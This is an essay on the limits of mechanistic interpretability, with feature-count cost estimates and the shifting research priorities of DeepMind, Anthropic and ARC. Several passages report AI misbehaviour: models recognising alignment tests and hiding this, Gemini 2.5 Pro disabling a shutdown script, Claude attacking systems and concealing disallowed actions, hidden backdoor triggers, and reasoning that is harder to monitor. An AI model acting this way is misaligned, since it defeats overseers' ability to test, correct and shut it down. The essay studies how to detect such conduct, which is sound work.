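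Amodei expects AI systems to do the labelling, and the counting limit makes this more realistic. If a layer could compute as many features as it can store, the list of features would grow exponentially with width. A layer with 12,288 dimensions, the width of Mistral Medium 3.5, has room for at least 22 trillion directions with overlaps of at most 0.1. Labelling them all at half a cent each would cost $110 billion. The central estimate from the counting limit is 85 million features, which would cost $420,000 to label. Doubling the width squares the number of directions but only roughly quadruples the estimate from the counting limit. A laboratory could keep up if its labelling budget grows with the size of its models.

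This argument does not cover a layer whose features follow a pattern. Such a layer could exceed the counting limit, but describing the pattern might then replace most of the list.

Labels that are easy to produce are also useful only if they are right. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point out that common methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. Without such tests, an automated system could label billions of readable ANDs that the model never uses.

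Even a good sparse autoencoder can miss much of what a model has learned. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them usually makes the model's predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Researchers who explained only the reconstruction would therefore be explaining a much weaker model.

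### If the neurons are already legible

The list would be far shorter if ordinary neurons were the right units, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that they mostly are. He and Olah found the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In that circuit, an image model seemed to spread a car feature over unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron recovers the car feature from that combination of neurons.

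Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have several jobs began with one and grew offshoots during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A gated neuron can output positive or negative values, and each sign is called a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and another 7% have two related ones, which leaves 2 to 4% not yet understood. He warns that these percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job.

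Mistral Medium 3.5 has about 2.5 million neurons in its MLPs, and so about 5 million poles. Labelling them all would cost around $25,000, compared with $37 million for the 7.5 billion features of the central estimate. The theory doesn't contradict Cammarata, since no theorem shows that training must produce layers that compute more functions than they have neurons.

Labeling every neuron would still fall far short of a complete account. Each neuron in Mistral Medium 3.5 has 36,864 weights, which hold about 74,000 bits at 2 bits each. A 60-character label has 480 bits, less than 1% of that. The label may correctly describe the neuron's strongest activations and leave out the others.

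The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested descriptions of neurons by how well they predict when a neuron is active. It concludes that neurons are sparse, predictable and easy to describe concisely, but its appendix includes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second use for tornadoes. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) highlights another result from the companion paper, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This result is encouraging for explaining typical behaviour but less so for a complete account, because a computation that matters on one input in a million has almost no effect on average loss.

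### Too complex to summarise

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that mechanistic interpretability is a mistaken approach. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which are complex systems with many weak connections between their parts. Since meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracing molecules, they think researchers shouldn't expect to explain a model neuron by neuron.

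They also point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, it should be possible to build a model orders of magnitude smaller.

A counting argument supports this for exact accounts, since almost no terabyte-sized files can be compressed to a kilobyte. But a complete account doesn't have to fit in anyone's memory. Engineers work on chips with billions of transistors by looking up the parts they need. Chips are easier to understand in one respect, because their designers deliberately divide them into modules, and nobody knows how far training divides a model in the same way.

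Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases is harder to answer. A short explanation keeps the general pattern and drops the exceptions, but they argue that the risks are often in the exceptions. The counting limits support this concern, since no general rule can replace these exceptions.

The counting limits have little bearing on explanations of single behaviours, so the track record matters more for that goal. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which researchers spent months finding the components behind one task. Those components worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns across many neurons for properties such as honesty and then strengthens or weakens them. This method needs only a few usable directions, not a list of computations,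 so the limits on the list's length don't affect it.

### Are there discrete features to list?

In *The "strong" feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind questions an assumption behind any list of a model's features. He separates the modest claim that some directions in a model correspond to concepts from the strong claim that the whole model consists of such features and their interactions. A model may behave according to a rule that it doesn't represent anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example of a chess program that tends to bring its queen out early, though no line of its code specifies this.

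The theorems about ANDs can't settle this, because they assume boolean features. If Smith is right, "how many features does this layer compute?" may have no definite answer. The budget in bits would still apply, because it doesn't depend on the units we use to describe a layer. A complete account could still exist, but it might not be a list of features. It would also be harder to prove that something is absent, because a model could deceive people without having any feature that represents deception.

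### Ruling out deception

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Today's methods make errors and miss things, and a failure to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He doesn't expect other current methods to be highly reliable either, so he recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards.

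The size estimates make his worry more concrete. A list that covered 99.9999% of a layer's 85 million features would still miss 85 of them, or about 7,500 across the whole model. Dictionaries tend to miss rare features, such as one designed to respond only to an unusual trigger. An extra AND takes up only about 25 of the layer's 2.1 billion bits, so we couldn't detect it by measuring how much of the weights' capacity is used.

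A probe can't reliably show that a model lacks a tendency such as lying. Suppose one feature marks false statements and another marks statements the model is about to make. A wide enough layer makes their AND readable even if its weights are random, so a probe might find "about to say something false" in a model with no tendency to lie. A guarantee therefore has to concern what the model uses, and establishing that takes interventions or proofs. Cryptographic results suggest that if someone has deliberately tampered with a network, even an efficient inspection of all its weights may not be enough for a guarantee.

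Showing that a model has a problem is much easier than showing that it has none, because one confirmed case is enough. Amodei's scan could therefore be valuable even if Nanda is right, as long as nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and six colleagues explained why their Google DeepMind team no longer aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. One main reason was that the team was disappointed by its own and others' progress towards full explanations. The other was that models had become capable enough to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising tests and exploiting flaws in a task's scoring.

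The post lists several obstacles to the old goal, and the theory bears on some of them:

- Features may be in superposition across layers as well as within them. Most of the theorems treat one layer at a time, so they probably make this problem look simpler than it is.
- Models increasingly work through long chains of thought and calls to tools. The results on chain of thought agree that this can greatly increase what a model computes.
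- Dictionaries leave errors that show no sign of going away. Larger dictionaries pick up new concepts from what used to be error, so the team doubts that interference is the whole explanation. The bounds don't predict how large these errors should be.
- Networks can compensate when researchers remove a part, which muddies the results of interventions. None of the limits concerns this.

The researchers' general impression is that networks have some understandable structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. They are willing to leave the heuristics unexplained. Counting arguments suggest a similar picture, but the researchers present theirs as a lesson from experience.

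The team now picks problems that matter for safety and judges methods by whether they help. Its leading example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to misbehave in 0% of existing alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The researchers needed to find only one direction that the model used, not the rest of the list.

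Sometimes the team didn't need to examine the model's internals. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script, its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. After the team clarified this in the prompt, the model always complied.

Google DeepMind doesn't rule out achieving the ambitious goal with more time and investment, and still thinks some researchers should pursue it. One commenter replied that choosing research by its expected payoff within ten years steers people away from fundamental discoveries, whose uses nobody can predict. We can't settle this disagreement with circuit complexity, because a limit on the length of a list of computations gives no estimate of how long the research would take.

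### Anthropic's change in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team kept the ambitious goal for longer. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team's main focus had been to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now prioritizes work that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

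The reasons are mostly about urgency. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions that weren't allowed, so Anthropic needs to find out why. Reading what a model writes may also become a less reliable way to catch such problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey adds that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that translating its internal activity into text is working better.

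*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator. It consists of two copies of a language model. The first turns an activation vector into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for an accurate reconstruction. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the researchers used the descriptions to find cases where the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output, and they confirmed these findings with other methods.

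Such a description can only be a summary. Identifying which 300 of 85 million features are active takes about 5,900 bits, or nearly 600 words at 10 bits per word. A shorter text may still give a good reconstruction, because the second copy can fill some gaps by predicting which features usually occur together. But the second copy would miss unusual features that the text leaves out. The training also doesn't directly reward descriptions for being faithful. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

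Anthropic has therefore stopped prioritizing a full decomposition, but its new work is still close to Amodei's aim of detecting most problems by 2027. The lack of a full decomposition doesn't by itself rule out meeting that target.

### Explanations that nobody has to read

A complete explanation could be useful without being readable, if a computer can calculate from it what we want to know. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, is trying to develop algorithms for this. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, gives his own view of the plan:

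1. Watch a model's training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Use this structure to improve an algorithm that estimates the model's behaviour from its weights.
3. Estimate how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe on a realistic range of inputs.
4. Train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

No step in ARC's plan requires a person to read an explanation. ARC also hopes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure without ever seeing one. With random testing, if a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion, testers would need to try about a billion inputs to expect a single failure.

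So far, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of an MLP with random weights. For a given accuracy, it takes less computation than sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. ARC conjectures that an estimator at least as good as sampling exists for every architecture with random weights. Trained weights aren't random, so the plan needs the structure from training. Winer also lists unsolved problems, such as how to describe the inputs that a real chatbot receives and how to define good behaviour mathematically.

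The length limits hardly matter here, since a computer can handle billions of terms. Interference may also be less of a problem. Proofs have to allow for the worst way many small errors could combine, while ARC's estimates often add terms that ARC has reason to treat as uncorrelated. Complexity theory gives less reason for optimism about the last step. ARC's results concern average accuracy, but training a model against an estimate may push it towards whatever the estimate misses. Winer therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate under such training. Given the hardness results, a method may work on typical networks and fail on unusual ones.

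### Splitting the weights or making them sparse

Parameter decomposition still aims for a readable account but starts from the weights. It tries to split them into components that add up to the original network, with only a few needed for any one input. If they add up exactly, nothing in the weights is left out. The counting limit suits this approach because it concerns the information in the weights.

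A full decomposition could still be very long. The simplest kind of component for one MLP matrix in Mistral Medium 3.5 consists of two lists with 40,960 numbers in total. About 8,600 such components contain as many numbers as the matrix. If each of 85 million features needed its own component, the account would be nearly 10,000 times as long as the matrix. To shorten it, researchers would need a more compact way to write the components, or components that each handle many related features.

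Another option is to train models that are easier to explain. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by forcing most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then traced small, understandable circuits for simple tasks. But sparser weights made the models less capable, and the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

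The theory suggests one reason that models without superposition would be inefficient. Without superposition, computing 85 million ANDs takes 85 million neurons, about 3,000 times as many as a layer of Mistral Medium 3.5 has. Each neuron needs only two nonzero input weights, for a total of 170 million, compared with 1.06 billion weights in the layer's MLP. A sparse layer could therefore compute the same list without more nonzero weights, but it would have to be far wider, and current hardware is much better at multiplying dense matrices than sparse ones. Google DeepMind's researchers acknowledge some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but they see no sign that the techniques will become efficient enough for frontier models.
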